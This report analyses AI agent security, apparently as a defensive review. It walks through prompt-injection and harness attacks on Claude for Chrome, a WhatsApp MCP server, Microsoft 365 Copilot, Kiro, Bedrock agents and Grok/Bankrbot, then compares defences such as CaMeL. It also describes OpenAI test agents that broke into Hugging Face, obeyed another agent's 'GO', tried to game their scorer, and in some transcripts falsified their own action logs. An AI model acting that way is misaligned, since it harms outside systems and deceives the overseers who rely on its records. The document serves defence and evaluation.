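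The prompt was Anthropic's own, and the attacker supplied no text for the model to follow. No second agent took part, and the flaw was the same whether the extension ran Opus, Sonnet or Fable. Manifold classed the attack as indirect prompt injection, but the fault was in the harness. This places it in the action layer, although that layer must again be defined more broadly because the forged click comes before the model has decided anything.

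By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in that mode, and 9.6 if the user had switched on "Act without asking". In both modes, the attack required the victim to already have a malicious extension installed.

The flaw remained after an earlier fix. In April, LayerX, another security company, had found that the extension trusted any script running on Anthropic's site, which let an attacker give Claude any prompt. LayerX could also forge the user's approval, because the extension didn't tie an approval to a specific action. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to the nine tasks, so an attacker could no longer choose the wording of a prompt but could still start a task.

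Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem, which "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News found the same code in the 7 July version and no patch as of 14 July. The problem also affects other companies' agents. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a September demonstration that covered agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon as well as Claude.

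### Three attacks through hostile text

In three other demonstrations, the model did follow a stranger's instructions, and the software around it failed to limit the damage.

For *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs, which sells protective software for agents, connected the coding tool Cursor to a malicious MCP server and a genuine one for WhatsApp. The malicious server offered a harmless tool until the user approved it, then changed the tool's description the next time the server started. The new description contained instructions for using the WhatsApp tool, and the agent followed them, sending the user's message history to the attacker's number. The agent never called the malicious tool, so sandboxing that tool's code would not have prevented the attack.

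The failure was in the model's reasoning, since the WhatsApp server correctly sent the message it was given. The harness was also partly at fault. It asked the user to confirm the message, as MCP recommends, but the confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number and left most of the text out of view. According to Invariant Labs, harnesses that showed users a tool's description at installation didn't tell them when it later changed.

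In a second experiment, the attacker had no server and only sent the victim a WhatsApp message, which made the agent leak the victim's contacts. Invariant Labs found this attack slightly harder and suggested that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions. It didn't report a success rate for either attack, so the difference in difficulty is only an impression.

EchoLeak, the second case, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents to answer questions. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how a single email could make Copilot send private data to an outsider without the user clicking anything. The email had to evade a classifier that looks for injections and then get around a filter on links. Links matter because the model can put private data into a web address on the attacker's server, and any request for that address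 delivers the data (Willison, 2025). Willison calls the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Simpler versions of the attack had already been demonstrated on a dozen products.

Both the model and the link filter failed. If the filter had worked, the model would still have obeyed the email, but the data could not have left by that route. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the security company Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft completed a patch in May. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3. It adds that customers did not have to do anything and that there was no evidence of malicious use. The lack of evidence is reassuring but not conclusive, because an attack that needs no click gives victims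 little to notice.

The third case concerns Kiro, a coding tool from AWS. The security company Intezer (2026), working with Kodem Security, built a web page that looked like ordinary documentation but contained hidden text. When Kiro fetched the page, the text led it to rewrite the file that lists its own MCP servers. Kiro then started a server that the attacker had defined, and the server ran code on the developer's computer. Smith reports in *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution* that Kiro did not ask the user to approve the change or the command.

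The model should not have followed the instructions in the page, but the harness also let it change the harness's own settings. That is more serious than an ordinary bad tool call, because new settings can give the agent abilities its owner never approved. AWS has deployed a fix. Intezer tested the attack on its own machine, so the test put no Kiro users at risk.

### A team of agents on Amazon Bedrock

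Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a group of agents on Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications. The target in *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* was an AWS sample application in which a supervisor directs three agents that forecast energy use, advise on solar panels and reduce peak demand. The attacker had an ordinary user's access to the chat window.

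The attack had four stages. Unit 42 first worked out whether requests went through the supervisor agent or directly to a specialist agent. It then got the supervisor to describe the other agents, had it pass a message unchanged to one of them, and used that message to control that specialist. The specialists revealed the gist of their instructions and the details of their tools. The solar agent also filed a false support ticket that requested a refund and free credits for the attacker.

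The supervisor and the solar agent failed because each accepted an instruction outside its role. The messages between agents arrived as the supervisor had sent them, and the ticket tool recorded what it received. The attack was therefore a reasoning failure that spread through messages, much like the false claims of authority in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Unit 42 didn't try the same attacks on a single agent, so the study can't show whether dividing the work among agents made the application easier to attack.

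Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock. It ran its attacks with Bedrock's prompt-attack filter and input screening off, and turning on the filter stopped every attack. After working with Amazon's security team, Unit 42 reported that input screening also blocks the attacks when customers configure it properly. The results apply to customers who leave the protections off, and Unit 42 doesn't estimate how many do. Unit 42's parent company sells a competing layer of protection.

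### A theft through two AI systems

In May 2026, an attacker stole cryptocurrency by getting Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to give an order to Bankrbot, an AI system that carries out transfers in response to plain-language commands. Grok had a cryptocurrency wallet assigned to it. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000.

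The attacker first sent Grok's wallet a membership token. According to the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy, the token gave the wallet permission to make transfers through Bankrbot. The attacker then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Grok's public reply contained a transfer order addressed to Bankrbot, which sent three billion tokens to the attacker. Bankrbot confirmed the transfer, but CryptoSlate reconstructed the earlier steps from posts on X.

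Grok translated the message correctly, as the attacker had asked. Its reasoning failed only if its developer had made it responsible for withholding strangers' payment orders. Bankrbot treated Grok's public reply as an instruction from the wallet's owner. Checking who had posted the reply would not have helped, because it did come from Grok. Bankrbot would have needed separate proof that someone with authority over the wallet wanted the transfer. The permission rules were also at fault if a stranger could expand a wallet's permissions by sending it a gift.

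A prompt-level test of Grok could easily have missed the problem. The reply itself was an accurate translation, and it led to a payment only because another system acted on it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a larger incident in July 2026, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability. No outside attacker was involved. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers (41, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026) and obtained limited private data.

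OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. But the agents could install software packages from a shared server, and they found they could leave each other messages there. They also used flaws in that server to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR working with a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

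Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI says a main cause of the incident was that the agents were searching for solutions online. METR concludes that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. The scorer had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

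Messages from other agents changed what some agents were willing to do. One agent reasoned that its task didn't permit harm to real systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, noting "GO authorization arrived!" Neither had authority to approve an attack. Of 533 agents that had already been on the message board for some hours, over 90% quickly joined the attack, although some others recognised the activity as unethical and left.

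All three layers failed: the agents chose to cheat, the package server didn't isolate its users, and the message board should not have existed. METR thinks the group reached some goals that a single agent probably could not have, partly because some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. But METR found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. There was no comparison run in which the agents couldn't communicate, so it is unknown whether one of them would have broken in alone.

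In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had also tampered with the log of its own actions, making it show one command while a different one ran. These were small tests of the technique, but the same tampering could mislead any study that scores an agent by its logged tool calls. Investigators would need a second record that the agent can't access.

METR's investigators worked on site for six days and used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

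OpenAI has since isolated such tests more strictly and now monitors the agents' written reasoning. It is also building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. The incident is weak evidence about the risk from OpenAI's commercial products, because the agents ran with reduced safeguards. In a later test, the ordinary ChatGPT harness and system prompt reduced a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

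### Attempts and criminal use

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt contains a hidden instruction to remember the site as a trusted source. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of AI-related links from email traffic and reported in February that it had found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory.

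The purpose was promotion, so these cases are closer to deceptive marketing than to theft. The prompt arrives as the user's own message, so training a model to give tool results a low priority would not protect against it. Microsoft, which sells security products, considers the technique widespread, but 50 is the number of different prompts, not of people who clicked or assistants that saved the entry.

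*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, a July 2026 paper described by CybersecAsia, shows that the same kind of weakness can do more harm. Its main target was OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. A single email could get the agent to store a false fact about its user, hide the change, and rely on the false fact in later answers and actions.

Criminals are also trying to make agents pay them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler, a web security company, found sites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. This is good evidence that criminals expect to profit from injection, but it would take a record of a payment to show that an agent obeyed the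 hidden text.

### Field evidence for each layer

The table shows how each layer performed in the seven main cases.

| Case | Evidence | Reasoning | Action | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | Demonstration | Worked | Failed | Not involved |
| WhatsApp | Demonstration | Failed | Confirmation box hid the attack | Not involved |
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | Failed | Link filter failed | Not involved |
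| Kiro | Demonstration | Failed | Failed | Not involved |
| Bedrock | Demonstration | Failed | Worked, with optional filters off | Delivered accurately |
| Grok and Bankrbot | Confirmed theft | Unclear for Grok | Permissions probably too easy to widen | Carried no proof of authority |
| Hugging Face | Confirmed intrusion | Failed | Failed | Channel should not have existed |

Claude for Chrome is the clearest case of a failure in the action layer alone, and Bedrock is the clearest case of a failure in reasoning alone. In the other cases, more than one component probably contributed, partly because products have several safeguards and an attack has to get past more than one of them to do damage. The proportions in the table mean little because these are well-documented cases, not a random sample.

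Messages between agents were central to both confirmed incidents, so the evidence for that layer is no longer limited to demonstrations. However, neither incident shows a failure of communication alone. The Hugging Face agents had already decided to cheat, and the theft also depended on the wallet's permissions. The best evidence for such a failure still comes from experiments, such as the test of three agents protected by CaMeL.

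## Trials of defences and the layer each protects

Training and filters make a model less likely to follow instructions in hostile text, but a trial can measure their effect only on the attacks it includes. Fixed rules in the harness limit what the model can do when it does follow such instructions. For example, a ban on sending email to strangers holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the code that enforces the ban works and no tool call can bypass it.

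### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI trains its models to rank its own system messages first, followed by the developer, the user and the tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B be the set of replies still open to the model, and Cᵢ the replies that satisfy the instructions of role i, starting from the top:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

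The model therefore follows a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with every higher-ranking one. Taken literally, this rule would let the travel assistant obey a stranger's email asking it to cancel the Bergen hotel, because the request contradicts nothing the user said. The developer has to add a standing instruction not to follow requests in emails.

To train GPT-5-Mini, the researchers wrote tasks with a simple high-ranking rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program to check whether the reply obeyed it. Another model wrote messages that conflicted with the rule, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. Afterwards, 127 paid testers attacked the original and trained models, refining their attempts and earning a bonus for success. Their attacks succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one. When the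 trained model also checked its own replies for violations, the success rate fell to 7.1%.

These tasks concerned what the model wrote, so this was a prompt-level test. The evidence on tool use is mixed. The trained model resisted 100% of the attacks in OpenAI's own fixed set of injections, up from 44%, but improved only from 88% to 91% on a public benchmark, CyberSecEval 2. The researchers also trained an attacker model against the finished version, and the attacker kept getting better at breaking it. The training made the model slightly less useful, as GPT-5-Mini's win rate in chat comparisons with an older model fell from 71% to 66%.

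*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports per-model results from Gray Swan's public contest. Among 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%.

Ranking instructions by source protects only the reasoning layer, and only against hostile instructions. It does not stop false information, such as a wrong conference date, which doesn't conflict with any higher-ranked instruction. Ranking may not help between agents either, because a sub-agent typically treats the orchestrator as its user, so hostile text copied into the orchestrator's message gets the user's rank. Warnings written into the prompt are no more reliable, since they had an uneven effect on delegation loops.

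### Classifiers that flag attacks

A classifier inspects tool results, planned calls or the model's internal state for signs of an attack. In the coding tests of Claude Fable 5.1, such safeguards cut successful attempts by more than three quarters but did not eliminate them. VentureBeat reports a smaller effect for Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, where safeguards lowered the chance of a breach within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

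A good result in one setting is weak evidence of a good result in another. According to The Decoder, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but the same model did very badly in the stronger coding test.

Gao and colleagues' detector, which is built from attention patterns, also considers the source of an instruction. It finds the passage that guided a tool call, looks up who supplied it, and checks whether that supplier has the authority the call requires. The travel company could let an email influence a flight search but not a cancellation. Running the detector requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

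The detector's main drawback is false alarms. If one call in a thousand were an attack, its false-alarm rate of 6.7% would produce about 70 false alarms for each attack it caught. Blocking every flagged call would interrupt a lot of ordinary work, and sending them all to a person would soon tire the reviewer.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL at Google DeepMind in 2025. It assumes that hostile text will fool any model that reads it, so it keeps such text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the mechanism. Applied to the Oslo request, with flight search as an ordinary tool, it works like this:

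1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool definitions, but no emails, web pages or tool results. It writes a short program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores each result in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs information from a text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools. This model reads the organisers' email and returns the new dates.
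4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, showing where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their records.
5. Before each call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their records against fixed rules. It might refuse, for example, to send booking details to an address that came from a web page.

The program could look like this:

```python
email    = find_email(sender="conference organisers")
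dates    = extract(email, "new conference dates")
flights  = search_flights(home_airport, "Oslo", dates)
bookings = list_bookings()
hotel    = extract(bookings, "reference of the Oslo hotel")
cancel_booking(hotel)
```

A stranger's email asking for the Bergen hotel to be cancelled has no effect, because the planning model never reads it and the program contains only one cancellation. An attacker can still corrupt the data. Hotels can add notes to a booking, and a malicious note might cause the second model to return the Bergen reference instead of the Oslo one. The interpreter could reject any reference that comes from text outsiders can edit. But the correct reference comes from the same server reply, so this rule would also block the cancellation the user wanted.

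In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured this drawback on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They ran CaMeL with its rules on and off, and compared it with Randori, a successor they built. The table counts only the attacked runs that finished.

| Agent | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rules off | 67% | 71% | 5 of 622 |
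| CaMeL, rules on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori, rules on | 75% | 65% | 2 of 864 |

In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the fixed plan is enough to stop the attack, because the program for the user's task lacks a step that the attack needs. The rules matter for the other 47, but they nearly halved the number of completed tasks. There were only 16 different tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

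Randori avoids most of this loss by letting the planning model approve particular uses of untrusted data when it writes the program, before it could have read anything hostile. For the Oslo request, it could approve the use of the hotel reference, but the hostile hotel note would then work again. Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues report that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. One was this same bill payment case, and the other counted as a success only because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word.

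Randori also closes a leak in CaMeL. When a program fails, CaMeL writes and runs another. An attacker could learn one bit of private data from whether a rule blocked each attempt, and could piece together a whole secret over many attempts. Randori tests its program on invented data and runs it on the real accounts only after it works. Garby and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that their language tracks data correctly.

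Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any tool runs. A company could require, for instance, that no plan cancel a hotel before it has found a replacement flight. If some path through the program breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the planning model revises the program. This avoids running a plan that would fail at its last step, but the checker can reject safe plans that contain loops.

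Planning in advance is much harder when an agent works through a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for screens it couldn't see. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could also disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent clicked on it by following a branch of its own plan.

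CaMeL is code in the harness that prevents a reasoning failure from causing an unplanned action. It does not fix a booking server that never checks ownership, or detect a false conference date. It also treats tool definitions as trusted, so a poisoned description like the one in the WhatsApp attack would reach the planning model.

### Separating private data, strangers' text and outside contact

Willison's "lethal trifecta" suggests a simpler rule that no agent should have access to private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world at the same time. The Frontier Model Forum describes this rule as an option for higher-risk uses.

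The travel assistant does all three. It reads the user's mail and bookings, strangers can write to it, and any page it opens receives a request that could carry data. The company could remove any one of these abilities:

- **Outside communication:** The assistant gets flights from one fixed service, opens no web pages, and writes only to approved recipients.
- **Untrusted content:** It reads mail only from approved senders and stays off the open web. An attacker who takes over an approved sender's account can still reach it.
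- **Private data:** It works without the mailbox or the bookings, so the user has to supply the dates and cancel the hotel.

Moving web search to a sub-agent does not satisfy the rule by itself. The orchestrator still holds private data, reads a report based on web pages written by strangers, and can send data out by including it in the next search task. The company has to either apply the rule to the connected agents as a group or have the harness restrict search tasks to dates and airports.

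The Forum supports the rule with a worked example rather than a trial. The rule is aimed at theft, so it does little against other harms. For example, an assistant whose only outside contact is the booking server could still obey a stranger and cancel the Bergen hotel.

### Isolation, permissions and confirmation

A sandbox works only if every route out of it passes through the same check. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three command-line agents already in use and found boundaries that one tool enforced and another did not. In one test, a process kept running after the agent had reported stopping it. A sandbox also cannot prevent leaks through permitted actions, such as a web request that contains a detail from an email.

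Narrow permissions limit each agent to the tools its job requires. When Paul and Nandy enforced these limits outside the model in a team of six agents, no agent could use another role's tools. But attacks through tool results still succeeded 34% of the time, down from 43%, presumably because a hijacked agent could misuse the tools it was allowed to use.

Permissions can also be temporary. For the Oslo task, the harness could issue a credential that only allows cancelling one named booking and expires after an hour. The Bergen hotel would then be safe even if the model obeyed the stranger. The Forum points out that expiring permissions are awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day.

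Someone also has to decide which permissions a task needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts agents with phone apps, whose developers can list the permissions once because each app has a fixed purpose. An agent receives a new task in ordinary language each time, and the permissions it needs can change as it works. The paper describes translating such requests into reliable rules as an unsolved problem.

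Human confirmation leaves the decision to the user, who would probably notice a request to cancel the wrong hotel. But people who see many requests may start approving them without reading them, and the Forum warns that this can create an "illusion of oversight". Groups of agents make this problem worse because they work in parallel and produce more than one person can review.

Asking users to approve fewer actions reduces fatigue but leaves gaps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked for approval of many commands that could contact unknown servers but ran a common network-testing command without asking. An injected instruction made the agent use that command to send out secret keys. Confirmation prompts also show only the tool call, so a user who approves a currency conversion cannot see that the tool's code will copy a password file.

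### Signatures and origin labels

Paul and Nandy tested four defences on their team of agents. They signed each message cryptographically and attached a record of its origin, placed filters around every agent, limited tools by role, and monitored for unusual message patterns. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded through each route.

| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Cascades |
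|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signatures and origin records | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing looks highly effective against attacks on messages but useless against hostile tool results, which is a good argument for combining it with other defences. The drawbacks were small. Signing added 3 milliseconds per message, all four defences together added 4.7% to the running time, and the filters wrongly flagged 2.3% of legitimate messages.

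Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile with the mechanisms. According to the paper, signatures stop every message attack except flooding the receiver with text, which had succeeded 28% of the time. If flooding still worked as well, the average for the four message attacks could not fall below 7%, yet the paper reports 2.8%. For the combined result, the paper gives an overall success rate of 4.2%, but weighting its own four figures by the number of attacks gives 3.2%. Paul and Nandy refined their attacks against the original system, not against the defences, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

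A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content is true. In the forum example, the sub-agent's signature on its mistaken report would be valid. A signature also doesn't prove authority, as the theft through Grok's genuine reply showed.

Origin labels address part of this problem by recording where each claim came from. The orchestrator could then see "anonymous forum post" beside the claim about the route and look for a better source. The harness has to attach the label, because a model that writes its own can leave it out. Even an accurate label would name a trustworthy source for a false claim if the attacker had broken into the airline's website.

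Peters-Gill and colleagues built origin labels into multi-CaMeL, a version of CaMeL for groups of agents. Each message has one field for instructions and another for data. The interpreter blocks any message whose instructions depend on a tool result, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. In the earlier example, the applicants' details would be in the data field, so the hidden instruction among them could not change the third agent's plan.

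On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL, averaged over five models. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without either defence, so the attacks were not very demanding. Multi-CaMeL covers only hierarchies, in which every agent has one superior, and would not fit the chains of delegation that Laws and colleagues attacked.

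Most of the loss in usefulness came from CaMeL itself. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. In some failures, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the orchestrator's program, written in advance, continued without adjusting for the different dates.

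### Fixed rules and useful agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the fullest case for fixed rules outside the model. It predicts that persistent attackers will get past any defence that relies on a model to separate instructions from data. A fixed rule applies whether a bad call comes from an attacker, a mistake or the model's own aims, and it still works when a model keeps attempting calls that the harness blocks. The paper examines eleven attacks on real products, and private information reached somewhere it should not have in all of them. *Ring-0 by Default* adds that a monitor built from a model is a weak substitute for fixed rules, because it judges text that the agent controls.

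The case against such rules is that they prevent useful work. Besides the banking results, Garby and colleagues cite a Haskell-based system that completed 15 of 21 tasks in a simulated team chat without its rules and 8 with them. Its developers concluded that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". One such task is paying a bill by following instructions in a file. Distinguishing this from an attack would require judging whether the file's contents were plausible, which is the kind of judgement people use a model for.

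Better models may reduce part of the performance loss. In the maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the two strongest models' scores by 13.4 points, compared with the average of 21.6. But Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without rules on data, and those rules nearly halved the number of banking tasks completed. A stronger planner can't complete a task that the rules forbid, even if it writes a better program.

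Fixed rules therefore seem most worthwhile for the few actions that can cause serious or permanent damage, such as paying a new recipient, deleting records or sending out credentials. For reading and searching, training and classifiers have much smaller drawbacks, and an occasional failure does limited harm if the agent can't act on it. Neither approach repairs faulty tool code, which still needs ordinary testing and fixing.

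| Defence | Reasoning | Action | Messages between agents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction ranking | Fewer obeyed injections; no help with false facts | Open | Weak if hostile text arrives inside an orchestrator's task | Slightly worse chat |
| Classifiers | Catch some injections | Mostly open | Help only if they inspect each agent's messages | False alarms |
| CaMeL | Blocks unplanned actions; false data remain | Checks calls; faulty tool code remains | Open | Many blocked tasks |
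| Multi-CaMeL | As for CaMeL | As for CaMeL | Keeps tool data out of instructions; false data remain | Slightly more failed tasks than CaMeL |
| Three-capability rule | Limits theft, not other harmful actions | Limits theft only if tools obey it too | Works only for the group as a whole | Loss of one ability |
| Isolation and narrow permissions | Limit the damage | Limit the damage from bad tools | Limit what a misled agent can do | Setup; tasks that need more access |
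| Human confirmation | Catches errors the user can recognise | Hidden tool behaviour remains | Catches little if the false claim looks plausible | Fatigue and delay |
| Signed messages | Open | Open | Expose forgery and alteration, not false content | A few milliseconds per message |

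## Designing a test that covers the whole agent

A prompt-level test can show whether a model will explain something forbidden or reveal a secret in its instructions. But much of what an agent does never appears in a written reply, as these examples from the travel assistant show.

| What the test misses | Example | Where it would show up |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made beside a refusal | The model fetches another traveller's bookings, then declines to share them | Log of tool calls |
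| Tool code | A currency converter also copies a password file | Record of files read and network traffic |
| Permissions | The booking server cancels any room, whoever asks | A test call from the wrong account |
| Stored memory | An email changes the saved preferences for a later trip | The preferences file and the next session |
| Messages the user never sees | The sub-agent's "unconfirmed" label disappears | A copy of each message as sent and as received |

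*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels of attack success. An attack can change the model's response, change the agent's goal or chosen action, or cause a verifiable change in an outside system. Benchmarks use "attack success rate" for all three, but a prompt-level test can detect only the first.

Prompt-level tests are still useful because they take few resources to run. A developer can send the same prompts to ten models before choosing one, repeat the test after an update, or screen attack wordings before trying them on a full agent. These tests also suit harms in the text itself, such as hate speech. Giving the model mock tools and recording its calls takes little more work, and reveals cases where the model refuses in its text but makes the forbidden call anyway.

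Model rankings from a test of one risk may not apply to other risks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them alike. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings and four random rankings would average 0.25. The benchmarks covered different risks, including harmful requests and indirect injection, so some disagreement is unsurprising.

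### How layer failures combine

Suppose an attacker tries every layer of the travel assistant during each task. In this invented example, the reasoning layer fails and causes harm in 5% of tasks, the action layer in 8%, and messages between agents in 4%. If the failures are independent, the share of tasks in which something goes wrong is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.08)(1 − 0.04) = 16.1%

Now suppose the developer tests only the reasoning layer and makes it ten times more reliable. The combined rate falls by just a quarter.

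| Invented failure rates | Reasoning | Action | Messages | Combined, if independent | Combined, if they fully overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5% | 8% | 4% | 16.1% | 8% |
| Reasoning ten times better | 0.5% | 8% | 4% | 12.1% | 8% |
| Every layer twice as good | 2.5% | 4% | 2% | 8.3% | 4% |

The result depends on the starting rates. If reasoning had failed in 30% of tasks, the same tenfold improvement would have cut the combined rate from 38% to 14%. A developer therefore needs the failure rates of the other two layers to know whether better reasoning is worth the effort, and a prompt-level test doesn't measure them.

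The last column shows the results if the layers fail on the same tasks. Full overlap lowers the combined failure rate to that of the worst layer. The improvement in reasoning then does not reduce that rate, because the action layer still fails on every task where reasoning used to fail.

Correlation has the opposite effect when one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the model follows the instructions in a hostile email in 5% of attacks, and a check on its tool calls would miss 10% of all attacks. If the failures are independent, harm occurs in 0.5% of attacks. If the check misses every attack that succeeds against the model, harm occurs in 5%, the same as without the check.

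*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often two checks miss the same action, using 560 harmful agent actions. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. A layer of fixed rules missed 13.4% by itself, but the rules and a judge both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent checks.

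A second check therefore seems most useful when it works differently from the first. Part of the judges' overlap may come from cases that are hard for any judge, although Yang could attribute only 32% to 62% of it to difficulty, depending on the method. No attacker in this study adapted to the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The rules also missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a set from a field they weren't written for.

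### Planting hostile content at each entry point

A fuller test starts with a list of every tool and the credentials it uses, every place where the agent stores information, and every channel between agents. The list should also include each component's responsibilities.

The tester then plants hostile content in one place at a time. The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) lists the places an agent may legitimately read during a task and hides an instruction in one of them. For the travel assistant, these would include emails, web pages, hotel notes, tool definitions and saved preferences. For each place, the tester needs to try both a command and a false fact, and do a run with neither for comparison.

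The tester also has to confirm that the agent received the attack. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited an injection benchmark in which 39 of 43 hostile texts never reached the agent. The benchmark's software inserted a text only if the description of its location matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it continued without an error and still counted the run as an attack. Shaw's replacement stops before the test if a location doesn't exist or if the user's task would never lead the agent to read it.

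An automated attacker can make a test unrealistic by changing things that no outsider could reach. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's account of its automated attacker, attacks must therefore be valid as well as successful. An attacker that is supposed to control one email, for example, must not edit the system prompt.

A memory test needs at least two sessions, one to plant a false entry and another to see whether it changes what the agent does in a later task. Chu found no such benchmark, but *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* describes AgentLAB, which tests planted memories in a later scenario.

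### Testing the action layer without the model

Next, the tester replaces the model with a script that sends fixed tool calls. *Parallax* (2026) calls this "Assume-Compromise Evaluation" because the script acts like an agent under an attacker's full control. A real model's refusals can hide the difference between strict and careless permission rules, because the dangerous calls it refuses to make never reach those rules.

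For the travel assistant, the script could try to cancel another customer's room through the booking server, use an expired credential, and send an email to an unapproved address. It should also make ordinary calls, since a server that rejects everything would pass a test containing only attacks.

A script can show whether the software enforces its rules, but not whether the rules are sensible. In tests of *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, a script sent a request to take a protected server out of service. Under a deliberately permissive policy, the request received valid authorisation and went through.

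The tools' own code needs a separate check. The tester runs each tool with decoy files and passwords and watches what it reads, changes and sends. *HarnessRisk* (2026) describes a suitable environment where each run gets a new workspace, imitation mail and payment services, and fake credentials. If the currency converter sent a decoy password to a stranger, the network record would show it.

### Altering messages between agents

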